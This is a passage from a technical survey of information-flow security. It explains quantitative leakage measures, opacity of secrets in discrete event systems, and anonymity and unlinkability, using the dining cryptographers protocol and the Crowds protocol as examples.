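The two measures give nearly the same value for the cosmic ray but differ by a factor of about 100 for the rare reveal. Min-entropy leakage reflects the doubling of L's chance, even though that chance rises only from one in a thousand to two in a thousand.

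Shannon entropy is still useful for bounding the length of a brute-force search, though it doesn't measure the chance that L's first guess is right. Smith cites a bound by Massey on the average number of guesses L needs if it can keep trying. If 27 bits of entropy remain, L needs at least 2²⁵ + 1 guesses on average, and for 27 unknown random bits it needs about 2²⁶. Entropy can also be easier to compute than vulnerability. *Symbolic Quantitative Information Flow for Probabilistic Programs* (2024) uses entropy-based measures to analyse programs and leaves efficient methods for vulnerability to future work.

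### What the observer stands to gain

Min-entropy leakage also misses some leaks, because it registers only changes that affect L's best guess. Suppose h is 0 with probability 0.9, and L sees the correct value of h four times in five. When L sees a 1, its probability for h = 1 rises from 0.1 to about 0.31. But 0 is still the better guess, so L's chance of being right stays at 0.9 and the min-entropy leakage is zero, although the mutual information is about 0.1 bits. If h records whether a patient has a rare disease, an insurer would care about the rise from 10 to 31 percent.

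A single guess is also the wrong model for many attacks. Smith compares program 1 with program 3, which always reveals all but the last three bits of the number. With one guess, L has about a 1/8 chance of being right against either program, so their min-entropy leakage is almost the same. With three guesses, L's chance rises to 3/8 against program 3 but stays at about 1/8 against program 1. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, program 1 may be more dangerous, because L can tell when it has revealed the number and guess only then.

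*Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) covers such cases by letting the analyst specify what each guess is worth. A gain function g(w, x) gives L's reward for guess w when the secret is x. L picks the guess with the highest expected reward, and the *g-leakage* compares that expected reward before and after L sees the output. The function can reward guesses that are close to the secret or partly correct, allow several tries, or penalise wrong guesses.

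Smith calculates that in an election with six voters, each equally likely to vote for either of two candidates, publishing the tally raises the chance of guessing all six votes from 1/64 to 7/64. A voter who cares only about her own ballot needs a different gain function, one that rewards L for guessing that ballot. Once the tally is published, L's best guess is that she voted with the majority, and L's chance of being right rises from 1/2 to 42/64, or about 0.66. This increase, a factor of about 1.3, may well worry her more than the sevenfold increase in the chance of guessing all six votes.

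One reason is that ratios can make a negligible change look large. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) considers 1,000 users with random 10-bit passwords and a system that reveals the password of one user, chosen at random. L's chance of guessing the whole list rises from 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 1/2⁹⁹⁹⁰, and its chance of guessing the password of a user of L's choice rises from 1/2¹⁰ to 1. Both chances increase by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 10 bits, but the first increase has no practical importance. Additive leakage, the paper's term for the chance afterwards minus the chance before, is almost zero in the first case and about 0.999 in the second. It is 0.989 for the cosmic-ray system and 0.001 for the rare reveal.

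Additive leakage can also be used when wrong guesses are penalized. Suppose L gains 1 for a correct guess, loses 1 for a wrong one and may decline to guess. Before the rare-reveal system runs, L does best to decline, so its expected gain is 0. Afterwards it guesses only if it has seen the word, and its expected gain is 0.001. The additive leakage is the difference, 0.001, but the ratio is undefined because it divides by zero. Mutual information is also an additive leakage, for a suitably extended kind of gain function, so choosing between Shannon entropy and vulnerability partly means deciding what L wants.

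When an analyst knows neither what L wants nor how likely each secret is, Alvim and colleagues recommend using the system's *min-capacity*, the largest min-entropy leakage under any prior. The analyst calculates it by finding the highest probability that any secret gives each possible output, adding these probabilities up and taking the logarithm of the sum. The sum is 990.01 for the cosmic-ray system. For the rare reveal, each of the 1,000 words can appear with probability at most 0.001, and the blank output has probability 0.999, so the sum is 1.999. Alvim and colleagues had earlier proved what they call the Miracle Theorem, that observing a system can multiply L's expected gain by at most this sum, for every prior and every gain function without negative values. So if wrong guesses carry no penalty, watching the rare-reveal system once can at most double L's expected gain.

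Min-capacity also detects the leaks that min-entropy leakage misses. In the disease example, the sum is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, so the capacity is about 0.68 bits. The sum is 1, and the capacity zero, only if each output has the same probability under every secret, which is the condition for L to obtain no evidence. So for a finite system that L observes once, min-capacity is zero exactly when secrecy holds under every prior.

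All these figures depend on how often L can use the system. Smith points out that testing one password and asking whether a secret number is at least as large as a given one both leak 1 bit, since each test has two possible answers. After ten tests, though, L can distinguish at most 11 cases by trying passwords, but up to 1,024 by halving the range each time. Mutual information differs between the two tests from the start. With 1,000 equally likely secrets, it is about 0.01 bits for the password test and 1 bit for the comparison. Repeated use also makes the rare reveal more likely. If H keeps the same word and L can run the system 1,000 times, L will see the word with probability 0.63.

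## Can an observer ever be certain that a secret condition holds?

Opacity applies to one chosen condition, such as "the user is in the clinic" or "the machine is in state 3", which is opaque if the observer L can never be certain that it holds. Mazaré introduced opacity in 2004 to analyse cryptographic protocols. *Modelling Opacity Using Petri Nets* (Bryans, Koutny and Ryan, 2005) extended it to systems in general, and *Opacity Generalised to Transition Systems* (Bryans, Koutny, Mazaré and colleagues, 2005) linked it to anonymity and other older notions. Much of the later work comes from control engineers, who model machines as automata.

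Opacity is appealing because it allows observers to learn information other than the secret. In an election, for example, they may know that a particular person voted, as long as they cannot find out how that person voted.

### A cover story for every secret

An automaton has a set of states, and events move it from one state to another. L sees some events and misses the rest. For a sequence of events s, let P(s) be what remains when we delete the events L cannot see. Some sequences are secret, for instance those that end in a secret state. The secret is opaque when

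for every secret sequence s, there is a non-secret sequence t with P(t) = P(s).

For every secret run, there is therefore another run that looks the same to L but on which the secret condition φ is false. If we take L's local state to be the list of events it has seen, this other run passes through a point in L's information set. So φ is opaque exactly when K_L φ is never true. L has perfect recall in this model, but it cannot count unseen events, so the system is usually not synchronous. Schoepe and Sabelfeld prove the same equivalence between opacity and lack of knowledge for programs in *Understanding and Enforcing Opacity*.

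The condition need not be local to H. In the masked-bit example, an analyst who wants to hide "h = k" can choose that as the condition, regardless of which agent holds k, and the system then fails the test.

Schoepe and Sabelfeld also show that a program satisfies noninterference exactly when every condition that restricts the secret inputs is opaque. As with H-local facts, it is enough to check one condition for each possible secret e, here "the secret is not e". Opacity of a single condition is a much weaker requirement than noninterference.

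### Protecting one answer or both

Opacity is one-sided, because it allows the observer L to know that the condition is false. In an example from Schoepe and Sabelfeld, a clinic occupies the rectangle with corners (200, 50) and (400, 150). A location service reports a user's true position if the user is outside the clinic, and (100, 200) if the user is inside. An observer who sees (100, 200) cannot be sure that the user is in the clinic, because someone standing at (100, 200) would produce the same report. But an observer who sees (5, 5) knows that the user is outside the clinic.

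Opacity allows an observer to learn that the secret condition is false, which is often harmless. When it is not, the analyst can require both the condition and its negation to be opaque, which Schoepe and Sabelfeld call symmetric opacity. For a condition local to H that is true at some points and false at others, symmetric opacity is f-secrecy with a function f that returns yes or no.

Their program for symmetric opacity reports a random position when the user is in the clinic. As printed, it draws the two coordinates separately, and redraws any x between 200 and 400 and any y between 50 and 150. It therefore never generates a position such as (300, 500), which is directly above the clinic on the map. An observer who sees that position knows it is real, so symmetric opacity fails. The program should redraw only when x and y are both in the clinic's ranges.

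### The secret was, is or will be true

An automaton with five states shows why the timing of the secret matters. It starts in state 0, and state 3 is secret. L sees a, b and c but not u.

| From | Event | To |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | u (unseen) | 1 |
| 0 | a | 2 |
| 1 | a | 3 (secret) |
| 2 | b | 2 |
| 3 | b | 3 |
| 3 | c | 4 |

L's *state estimate* is the set of states the system could be in, given what L has seen.

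| L has seen | State estimate |
|---|---|
| nothing | {0, 1} |
| a, then any number of b's | {2, 3} |
| the same, then c | {4} |

Each estimate contains a non-secret state, so L never knows that the system is in state 3. But c can occur only in state 3, so an observer who sees "ac" knows that the system was there one step ago.

Yin (2026), in *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems*, surveys the versions of opacity that researchers have defined to deal with different moments:

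- *Current-state opacity:* L never knows that the system is in a secret state now.
- *Initial-state opacity:* L never knows that the system started in a secret state.
- *K-step opacity:* L never knows that the system was in a secret state at a particular moment within the last K observations.
- *Infinite-step opacity:* the same, however long ago the moment was.
- *Pre-opacity:* L never knows, a given number of steps ahead, that the system is going to enter a secret state.

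The example satisfies current-state opacity, which is K-step opacity with K = 0, but not 1-step opacity. If we change c so that it loops at state 3, the estimate after "ac" becomes {3}, and current-state opacity fails too.

For initial-state opacity, suppose the original system can start in state 0 or state 1, and starting in 1 is the secret. L cannot discover that the system started in 1, because a system that starts in 0 can move to 1 through the unseen event u and then do the same things. Without u, seeing "ac" would reveal that the system started in 1. For pre-opacity, suppose state 4 has a single exit, which leads to another secret state. If the system never stops, an observer who has seen "ac" knows that the system will enter that secret state.

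A finite K makes sense for secrets that expire, such as the present position of a delivery van. For a system with n states, there is also a largest K worth considering. Balun and Masopust (2021), in *Comparing the Notions of Opacity for Discrete-Event Systems*, cite a proof that (2ⁿ − 2)-step opacity already implies infinite-step opacity, so with five states it is enough to look back 30 steps. They also show how to convert any of the versions they study into any other in polynomial time. (They do not cover pre-opacity.)

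Even infinite-step opacity does not always hide the fact that the system has been in a secret state. Suppose exactly two runs look like "aa" to L. On one, the system is in a secret state after the first a, and on the other after the second. When L sees "aa", it knows that the system has been in a secret state, but not at which of the two moments. In *Strong current-state and initial-state opacity of discrete-event systems*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2021) address this with strong current-state opacity, which requires every run that ends in a secret state to look the same to L as some run that never visits one. The requirement does not apply to runs that pass through a secret state and end elsewhere. The five-state example satisfies it, since the run to state 3 looks the same to L as the run to state 2, yet L still knows from "ac" that the system has visited a secret state. To hide every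 past visit, the analyst has to extend the requirement to every run that has ever passed through a secret state.

The set of secret states can also change during a run. *Generalized Current-State Opacity With Dynamically Changing Secrets* (You, Wang and Seatzu, 2021) gives an example in which the secret set is sometimes {A, B} and sometimes {B, C}. After a certain observation, the system is either in A while {A, B} is secret, or in C while {B, C} is secret. L does not know the current state or the current secret set, but it knows that the state is in the secret set.

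### Computing what the observer knows

To check current-state opacity, an algorithm builds every estimate L could ever have:

1. Begin with the starting states and every state that the system can reach from them through unseen events.
2. For each event L can see, collect the states to which that event leads from the current estimate. Add every state that the system can then reach unseen.
3. Repeat step 2 for each new estimate until no new ones appear.

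The system is opaque if no estimate consists entirely of secret states. In the example, the algorithm stops after finding {0, 1}, {2, 3} and {4}.

The other versions need small changes to the algorithm. For initial-state opacity, it tracks the starting state along with each current state. For K-step opacity, it combines a forward estimate with a backward one. In the example, the forward estimate after a is state 2 or 3, and the backward estimate is state 3, because c can follow only from there. The system was therefore in state 3 after a.

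A system with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of states, which is over a billion for 30 states, and in the worst case the algorithm has to visit a large share of them. A cleverer algorithm is unlikely to avoid this growth in general, because the problem is PSPACE-complete, as is checking nondeducibility on inputs, which Cassez and colleagues studied. Yin attributes the difficulty to the form of the definition, in which *every* secret run must have *some* cover story. Balun and Masopust report that current-state opacity is PSPACE-complete even for deterministic automata with only three events, one of them unseen. Their algorithm for infinite-step opacity still reduces the exponential part of the running time from 2²ⁿ to 2ⁿ, which for 20 states means from about a trillion to about a million.

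Deciding whether at least one secret run looks the same to the observer as a non-secret run takes much less computation than deciding whether every secret run does. *Opacity of Discrete Event Systems under Sensor Attacks* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives polynomial-time algorithms for this weaker question. Such an algorithm needs to follow only two runs at once, and a system with n states has only n² pairs of states. The answer matters to an engineer who wants the opposite of opacity, for example so that a monitor can always detect a fault.

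With infinitely many states, the list of estimates may never end. A Petri net represents a system by tokens that move between places, and if a place can hold any number of tokens, the net has infinitely many states. Bryans and colleagues proved that an algorithm can decide their versions of opacity for nets with finitely many states, but no algorithm can do so for Petri nets in general. Opacity is also undecidable for timed automata, which add clocks to a finite automaton, so that L may learn from when an event happens as well as from the event itself. According to Yin, the timed problem becomes decidable under restrictions, such as a limit on the number of clocks or on the length of a run.

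### Opacity and chance

When the system makes random choices, there are two common ways to relax the requirement that L never be certain. One limits the probability that a run reveals the secret. The other keeps the probability that L assigns to the system being in a secret state below a threshold after every possible observation.

Two variants of the five-state example show how these limits differ. In both, c loops at state 3 if it occurs at all.

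- *Likely but never certain:* u occurs before a with probability 0.99, and c never occurs. No run reveals the secret, so the probability of a revealing run is 0. But after a, L is 99 percent sure that the system is in state 3.
- *Rarely revealed:* u occurs with probability 1/2. After a, the system takes one more step, which in state 3 is c with probability 0.001 and otherwise b. In state 2 it is always b. A run reveals the secret with probability 0.0005, but when that happens L's confidence is 1.

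Both systems satisfy a limit of 0.01 on revealing runs but violate a limit of 0.9 on L's confidence. The limit on confidence is stricter in general, since L's confidence reaches 1 whenever a run reveals the secret. Arguably, though, it rejects the first system for the wrong reason. Before seeing anything, L was already 99 percent sure that the system would go to state 3, and L learned nothing new from seeing *a*. Probabilistic secrecy restricts what L learns, whereas the limit on confidence restricts what L believes.

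The limit on revealing runs is also easier to check. An algorithm can find the revealing estimates as before and then calculate the probability of reaching one. L's confidence, by contrast, can take infinitely many values. Suppose that u occurs with probability 1/2, that b always follows in state 2, and that b follows in state 3 with probability 0.9 at each step. After a and n further b's, the estimate is still {2, 3}, but L's probability for state 3 is

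0.9ⁿ / (1 + 0.9ⁿ),

which is 0.5 at first, then about 0.474, then about 0.448, and never the same twice. An infinite number of values does not by itself make a problem undecidable. But Yin explains that this one is closely related to the emptiness problem for probabilistic automata, which asks whether any input makes such an automaton accept with more than a given probability, and which no algorithm can solve in general. Researchers therefore use approximations, or conditions that guarantee opacity but reject some opaque systems.

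### Making a system opaque

If a system fails the check, its designer can restrict what it does or change what L sees. The standard way to restrict it is to add a *supervisor*, a controller that watches some events and blocks others. When c loops at state 3, a supervisor that blocks c makes the example opaque, because L's estimate then stays at {2, 3}.

Whether a supervisor works can depend on whether L knows about it. Suppose the owner wants the system to reach state 3. The supervisor can see u, so it blocks a until u has occurred, and it also blocks c. The only run left is u, then a, then b's. When L sees a, its estimate depends on what it knows:

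- if L does not know about the supervisor, it thinks the system is in 2 or 3;
- if L knows the supervisor's policy, it knows that the system is in 3.

The cover story through state 2 works only on an observer who does not know that the supervisor has made it impossible. A cautious designer would assume that L knows the supervisor's policy, as Bryans and colleagues assume that L knows how the system works.

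That assumption makes the design problem circular, and therefore much harder. The designer needs L's estimates to choose what to block, but those estimates depend on every run that the finished supervisor will allow. Researchers can solve the problem in some cases where one party sees everything the other sees. Nobody has found a general solution in almost 20 years for cases where L and the supervisor each see events that the other misses.

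Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control with a Priori Unknown Supervisors*, solve an intermediate case in which L does not know the policy in advance but overhears each decision as the supervisor sends it, perhaps over an insecure network. They turn the design problem into a game in which the supervisor must keep L's estimate from ever containing only secret states. Their algorithm finds a suitable supervisor whenever one exists, regardless of which events the supervisor and L each observe.

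The timing of the messages can leak information too. Suppose the supervisor in the five-state example always allows a and blocks only c, but sends a decision after every event it sees. When u occurs, it sends the same decision again. L cannot see u, but it infers from the repeated message that u has happened, so after a occurs it knows the system is in state 3. This leak disappears if the supervisor sends a message only when its decision changes, which is the other arrangement that Cui and colleagues study. *Buffered control for opacity in timed automata* (2026) also reduces a control problem to a two-player game, in this case for timed automata. The controller must keep L's beliefs from revealing the secret without stopping the system from finishing its run.

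Designers can instead leave the system unchanged and edit its output by inserting false events, or by deleting or replacing real ones. The location service does this when it reports (100, 200) for users in the clinic. This defence, too, may depend on L not knowing the editing rules. Suppose (100, 200) is a private house, and the service reports nothing for users who are there. If L takes reports at face value, it will think that a user in the clinic is at the house, but if it knows the rules, it can infer from the same report that the user is in the clinic. Editing also makes the output less useful to people entitled to it, so some designs let a friendly recipient decode the edited version.

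An outside attacker may also tamper with what an observer sees. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, an attacker can change the event c into f on its way to the observer. A sequence that normally looks like "ac" may then look like "af", as a secret sequence does. An observer who knows about the tampering cannot tell which sequence occurred. One who does not know will be certain that the secret sequence occurred, and will be wrong if the attacker changed c into f. Such mistaken certainty is not knowledge in the sense used so far, since L can know only what is true, but it can still do harm, for instance if the observer acts on a false accusation.

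### Intruders that act

Most work on opacity assumes that the observer, L, only watches the system. Li and Hadjicostis (2025), in *Synthesis of State-Attack Strategies for Anonymity and Opacity Violation*, also let L ask whether the current state belongs to a particular set and receive a truthful answer. L chooses when to ask, but can do so only a limited number of times. They then distinguish whether L might learn the secret from whether L has a strategy that guarantees it will, whatever the system does.

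Suppose that, in the five-state example without c, L can ask once whether the system is in state 2. After a, L's estimate is {2, 3}. If L asks now and the answer is no, L knows that the system is in the secret state, so the system is no longer opaque. If the answer is yes, the system will stay in state 2 forever, and L has no secret visit to detect. L therefore cannot force a violation of opacity, but it can always find out the exact state, because either answer leaves only one possibility. Li and Hadjicostis treat L's ability to do this as a separate kind of violation, and give algorithms that check for each kind and construct a strategy for L where one exists.

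For H, the possibility of a leak is what matters. Asking whether L can force one is closer to Jamroga and Tabatabaei's effective security, which also ignores leaks that L cannot count on.

L may also interfere with the system. Yin describes intruders that override a supervisor's decisions, or that alter the events a supervisor sees so that it steers the system into revealing the secret. Many of these attackers try to avoid detection, which limits what they can change. Yin argues that researchers need models of attackers with particular goals and limited resources, because most existing work considers the worst possible attacker.

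### Hiding what someone knows

Sometimes the secret is that somebody knows something. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2024) study this case, called *higher-order opacity*, in *On Epistemic Properties in Discrete-Event Systems*. L must never know that a user U knows φ, so K_L K_U φ must never be true.

In one example, a robot moves among regions joined by bridges and by red and blue checkpoints. A control station sends the robot a message only when it knows that the robot is somewhere with a signal. An intruder wants to intercept the message, and succeeds if it knows that the station knows the robot is somewhere with a signal. The station and the intruder can both detect bridge crossings (g), but only the station detects red checkpoints (r) and only the intruder detects blue ones (b).

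If the robot crosses a bridge straight to region 7, which has a signal, both observers see g. The station knows where the robot is, and the intruder knows that it knows. A longer route to region 5 is safe:

| | Events | Station sees | Intruder sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual route | r, b, g, r | r, g, r | b, g |
| Cover story | b, r, g | r, g | b, g |

On the actual route, the station knows that the robot has a signal, but on the cover story it would not, because after r and g the robot could be in region 5, which has a signal, or region 6, which does not. The intruder cannot tell the two routes apart, so it doesn't know whether the station knows.

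Checking such properties can take doubly exponential time, since an algorithm has to track L's estimate of U's estimate. Cui and colleagues identify some types of property that can be checked in singly exponential time.

The condition *You don't know what I know* may not reassure U unless U also knows that it holds. *High-order estimation-based properties and high-order observers for labeled finite-state automata* (2024) therefore adds a third level, at which U must know that L does not know what U knows. This level is redundant if higher-order opacity holds on every run, because U knows the system and so knows whatever is true on every run. It matters when only some runs are safe, as in the robot example, where U has to work out from its own observations whether the robot has taken a safe route.

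## Can an observer tell who acted, or that two acts had the same author?

An anonymous donor wants to hide that she made the gift, though the gift itself may be public. In *Anonymity and Information Hiding in Multiagent Systems*, Halpern and O'Neill write θ(i, a) for the fact that agent i has performed action a or will perform it later in the run. Their definitions of anonymity differ in how much the observer, L, may know about such facts.

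### Who could have done it?

The weakest definition is *minimal anonymity*, which requires that ¬K_L θ(i, a) hold at every point, so L never knows that i performs a. L may still have only two suspects, or think that either i did it or nobody did.

The stronger definitions require more suspects. Each applies at every point where θ(i, a) is true.

- *Total anonymity:* P_L θ(i′, a) holds for every agent i′ other than L.
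- *Anonymity up to a set S:* P_L θ(i′, a) holds for every agent i′ in S.
- *k-anonymity:* P_L θ(i′, a) holds for at least k agents, who may be different agents at different points.

L always thinks it possible that the real performer did it, so 1-anonymity requires nothing.

Total anonymity implies minimal anonymity if there are at least three agents, including L, and at most one of them performs the action. Halpern and O'Neill observe that a student with only one roommate can't leave out dirty dishes anonymously. The second condition matters because if L knows that all the other roommates left dishes out, total anonymity still holds, since each of them could have done it, but minimal anonymity fails, since L knows that each of them did. An analyst can avoid this by numbering the occurrences and asking who left dishes out first, second, and so on.

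The definitions cover future actions because L can know that i is responsible for an action without ever knowing that i *has* acted. This happens, for example, if L gets a signal that i is about to act but never finds out when i does.

Total secrecy protects i's whole state, but it doesn't always protect i's anonymity. If i's state includes a plan that determines whether i will act, then θ(i, a) is local to i, and total secrecy implies minimal anonymity unless i acts on every run. If i acts only when a message arrives from someone else, θ(i, a) may not be local to i, so total secrecy may not hide it. Total secrecy also doesn't imply total anonymity, because L can learn that i′ has an alibi without learning anything about i. Anonymity doesn't imply secrecy either, because L may still learn everything else about i.

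### Three diners and a bill

Chaum (1988), in *The Dining Cryptographers Problem*, describes three cryptographers at a restaurant, here called Ann, Ben and Cat. Their waiter tells them that someone has arranged to pay the bill anonymously. It may be one of them, or it may be the US National Security Agency (NSA). They want to know whether the NSA is paying, but without exposing a payer at the table. They proceed as follows:

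1. Each pair of diners tosses a fair coin that only those two can see.
2. Each diner announces whether the two coins she can see are the same or different.
3. A diner who is paying says the opposite of what she sees.

If nobody is paying, the number of diners who say "different" is even. If heads is 0 and tails is 1, each announcement is the XOR of two coins, and in the XOR of all three announcements each coin appears twice and cancels out. A payer flips one announcement, which makes the number odd.

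Suppose Ann isn't paying and sees two heads. She says "same", Ben says "different" and Cat says "same". The number of "different"s is odd, so Ann knows that Ben or Cat is paying. She can't tell which, because she can't see the coin between them.

| Hidden coin | Ben sees | Cat sees | Who said the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | same | same | Ben |
| tails | different | different | Cat |

The hidden coin is fair, so Ann learns nothing about which of the two is paying. The coin acts as a mask, as in the earlier example of the masked bit. The same reasoning works when Ann's own two coins differ.

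When a diner other than Ann pays, the payment is anonymous up to the two other diners with respect to Ann. Any diner's payment is anonymous up to all three with respect to someone at the next table who hears only the announcements. If the NSA is paying, everyone learns that no diner is. The definitions allow this because they require anonymity only for an agent who acts.

With more diners, some can pool what they know. Chaum represents each diner as a dot and each shared coin as a line between two dots. Removing the colluders and the lines for the coins they know leaves the other diners in one or more connected groups. The colluders learn only whether each group contains an odd or even number of payers. If five diners sit in a circle and share coins only with their neighbours, two of them can expose a diner who sits between them. If every pair shares a coin, the same two colluders can't tell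 the other three apart.

### How likely is each suspect?

These definitions are possibilistic, so they don't account for a biased coin, just as they wouldn't account for a biased mask. If the hidden coin almost always lands heads, Ann has good reason to suspect Ben, but his payment still counts as anonymous up to Ben and Cat.

Halpern and O'Neill therefore add probabilistic versions. An action a is *α-anonymous* if, whenever i performs it, L's probability for θ(i, a) is below α. It is *strongly probabilistically anonymous* up to S if L's probability for i is also the same as for every other agent in S. A slightly weaker condition requires only that L consider i no more likely than anyone else in S to have performed a. Reiter and Rubin's *Crowds* calls this *beyond suspicion*.

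Equal probabilities can be too much to ask. If someone gives Cornell University $5,000,000, a few wealthy people with connections to Cornell are obvious suspects from the start. The donor can reasonably ask only that L learn nothing more about who gave the money than that somebody did. This is *conditional anonymity*. Whenever L knows that someone other than L performs a, it requires

L's probability for θ(i, a) = μ(θ(i, a) | someone other than L performs a),

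where μ is the prior probability on runs. This is like probabilistic secrecy for a single fact, except that L may learn that the action takes place.

Chaum's proof establishes conditional anonymity for the diners. Suppose that when a diner pays, it is Cat with probability 0.8 and Ann or Ben with probability 0.1 each. If Ann isn't paying and hears an odd number of "different"s, she should assign probability 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, to Cat having paid. That probability is high only because of Cat's reputation for generosity.

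Conditional anonymity doesn't imply even minimal anonymity. If only one person could ever have made the gift, L is certain who the donor is from the start, so the system reveals nothing new and conditional anonymity still holds. A donor who wants to avoid being identified at all, not just through the system, also needs a limit on the final probability L assigns to them being the donor.

### Hiding in a crowd

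Reiter and Rubin designed Crowds to hide who is requesting a web page. The user's program sends the request to a random member of a group, possibly the user. Each member who receives it forwards it to another random member with probability p, and otherwise submits it to the web server.

The sender's anonymity depends on who is watching. The server receives the request from a random member, so the sender is beyond suspicion. An eavesdropper on the sender's connection sees a request go out that never came in, and so knows who sent it.

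Corrupt members of the crowd are an intermediate case. They can read any request that passes through them, and their best guess is that the sender is whoever passed it to the first of them. Reiter and Rubin say that the sender has *probable innocence* if this guess is right with probability at most 1/2, given that a corrupt member receives the request. For n members, of whom c are corrupt, they calculate this probability as

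1 − p(n − c − 1)/n.

When p is above 1/2, this is at most 1/2 exactly when

n ≥ p(c + 1)/(p − 1/2).

With p = 3/4 and three corrupt members, the smallest crowd is therefore 3 × 4 = 12. We can check this step by step:

- The sender's program picks a corrupt member straight away with probability 3/12 = 1/4.
- A corrupt member receives the request at some stage with probability 4/7.
- So if a corrupt member receives it, the probability that it came straight from the sender's first step is (1/4)/(4/7) = 7/16.
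- In the other 9/16 of cases, the first corrupt member received it from one of the nine honest members, each equally likely. One of these is the sender, since a request can return to where it started. This adds 1/16.

The total is exactly 1/2. With 11 members it would be about 0.52. Halpern and O'Neill equate probable innocence with 0.5-anonymity, but their definition requires a probability strictly below 1/2, which takes 13 members.

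Under probable innocence, the sender can still be the most likely suspect. In the crowd of 12, the member who passed on the request has probability 1/2 of being the sender, and the other eight honest members have 1/16 each. A larger crowd helps mainly by making a corrupt member less likely to see the request. With 1,200 members, a corrupt member sees it about 1 percent of the time. When that happens, guessing that the member who passed it on is the sender is still right about 25 percent of the time, while each other honest member has a probability of only about 0.06 percent. Once a corrupt member has seen the request, this guess is right with probability above 1 − p in a crowd of any size.

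These figures also assume that the corrupt members had no prior suspicions. In the crowd of 12, receiving a request from a given member multiplies the odds that she was the sender by 8. If the corrupt members thought this 50 percent likely beforehand, they should then think it 89 percent likely. *Probable Innocence Revisited*, by Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, analyses two definitions of probable innocence, and prior suspicion is one reason to distinguish them. Reiter and Rubin's condition limits how often the guess is right, whereas 0.5-anonymity limits what L believes. When L suspects some members more than others, one condition can hold while the other fails.

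A member who only forwarded the request looks as guilty as one who sent it. Neither definition protects her, since both are about the actual sender. She might want such protection because Crowds can make her submit other people's requests from her own computer.

### Did the same person do both?

*A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (Pfitzmann and Hansen, 2010) calls two or more items *unlinkable* if an attacker cannot sufficiently distinguish whether they are related. The items may be messages, actions or people. Two messages are related, for example, if they have the same sender.

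The epistemic version, which Halpern and O'Neill sketch, says that actions a and b are linked for L when

K_L (some agent performs both a and b).

Two acts are minimally unlinkable if the observer L never knows that they had the same author. Pfitzmann and Hansen's stricter definition also requires that L cannot tell that they had *different* authors. This can matter because if L knows who wrote one message and that someone else wrote the other, it can rule out the first author for the second message.

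Two actions can be both anonymous and linked. Chaum suggests signing untraceable messages with a *digital pseudonym*, which can be a public key. Anyone can check that two signatures were made with the same key, but only its holder can produce them. Suppose someone signs three posts on a company forum as "Heron", and L can see which employees are online when each post appears.

| Post | Employees online |
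|---|---|
| 1 | Dan, Eve, Fay, Gus |
| 2 | Dan, Eve, Hal, Ida |
| 3 | Dan, Fay, Hal, Jon |

After the first post, L has four suspects. The signatures show that one person wrote all three posts, so only Dan and Eve remain after the second, and only Dan after the third. If the posts were unsigned, and any employee online could have written each one, L would still have four suspects for each post at the end, giving 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible combinations of authors.

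L now knows that Dan also wrote the first post, which was 4-anonymous when he wrote it. If the model includes the later posts, this violates anonymity under Halpern and O'Neill's definitions, which require L to remain ignorant of θ(i, a) at every later point. An analyst who models only one post will prove that Heron is anonymous, just as the analyst who modelled a single query proved that the masked bit was safe.

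Besides a signature, an observer can use timing, style and recurring grammatical errors to link messages, as Pfitzmann and Hansen mention. They also point out that the set of suspects for a given act can't grow if the attacker forgets nothing, so a link that L discovers years later can still expose an author.

Crowds would have the same problem if a user's program chose a new path for every request. Suppose the corrupt members of the 12-member crowd receive two requests on different paths and can tell, perhaps from the content, that both have the same sender. If they received both from the same member, the probability that she is the sender rises from 1/2 to 8/9. Over many linked paths, they will receive the request from the sender about half the time and from each of the other honest members about one time in sixteen.

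Reiter and Rubin therefore make each program use a single path for all its requests and change it only when a member on that path fails or new members join. If only the new members created paths, it would be obvious whose they were, so all members create new paths at the same time. Crowds admits new members in batches to keep such changes rare, and warns users not to continue browsing related pages after a change.

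Changing pseudonyms often makes it harder to link an author's acts. Pfitzmann and Hansen distinguish several kinds of pseudonym by how widely they are used. Someone may use a person pseudonym, such as a mobile phone number, in every part of their life. A relationship pseudonym is for one communication partner, and a transaction pseudonym is for one transaction. The narrower the use, the less an observer can link. But Heron can't build a reputation without reusing the name, so an author who wants to be trusted has to accept some linking.

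Unlinkability doesn't imply anonymity either. Suppose Dan signs one letter with his real name, and L can't tell whether he also wrote a second, unsigned letter. The two letters are unlinkable, even though L knows who wrote the first. But L can't know who wrote the second letter as well, because it would then know whether the same person wrote both.

### Rival accounts and what programs can check

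Schneider and Sidiropoulos, in *CSP and Anonymity*, define anonymity without mentioning knowledge. CSP is a notation that describes a process P by the sequences of events it can perform. Let A be a set of events that differ only in who performs them, such as "donor 0 gives" and "donor 1 gives". The function f_A replaces every event in A with the same dummy event, and its inverse replaces each dummy with any event in A. P is *strongly anonymous* on A when

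f_A⁻¹(f_A(P)) = P.

In other words, we can take any sequence that P can perform, change who acted, and get another sequence that P can perform.

Their example is a charity with two possible donors, only one of whom gives. Donor 0 always gives 5 and donor 1 always gives 10. The charity then announces its thanks. If the amounts are public, anonymity fails, because changing the donor produces a sequence in which donor 0 acts and 10 arrives, which is impossible. If the amounts are hidden, anonymity holds. In a variant, donor 1 makes two payments. Anonymity still holds if L can't see payments, but it fails if L can count sealed envelopes as they arrive.

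Halpern and O'Neill prove that strong anonymity is equivalent to anonymity up to the set of possible performers if the action happens at most once in a run and the observer L sees everything except who performed it. To model an observer that sees less, they change L's local state, whereas in CSP the analyst has to transform the process first.

The advantage of the CSP definition is that a program called FDR can check it automatically for processes with finitely many states. If the check fails, FDR returns a sequence of events that shows why. Schneider and Sidiropoulos use it on the dining cryptographers, and Wolff, Berthold and colleagues (2002) use it to analyse networks of *mixes*, servers that collect messages, disguise them cryptographically and send them on in a different order.

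Sequences of events carry no probabilities, however, so this check can't detect a biased coin. Schneider and Sidiropoulos also note that anonymity can disappear when a designer settles choices that the model left open. The dining cryptographers' protocol passes the check if each coin may land either way, but if the coins in the finished system always land heads, Ann can work out who is paying.

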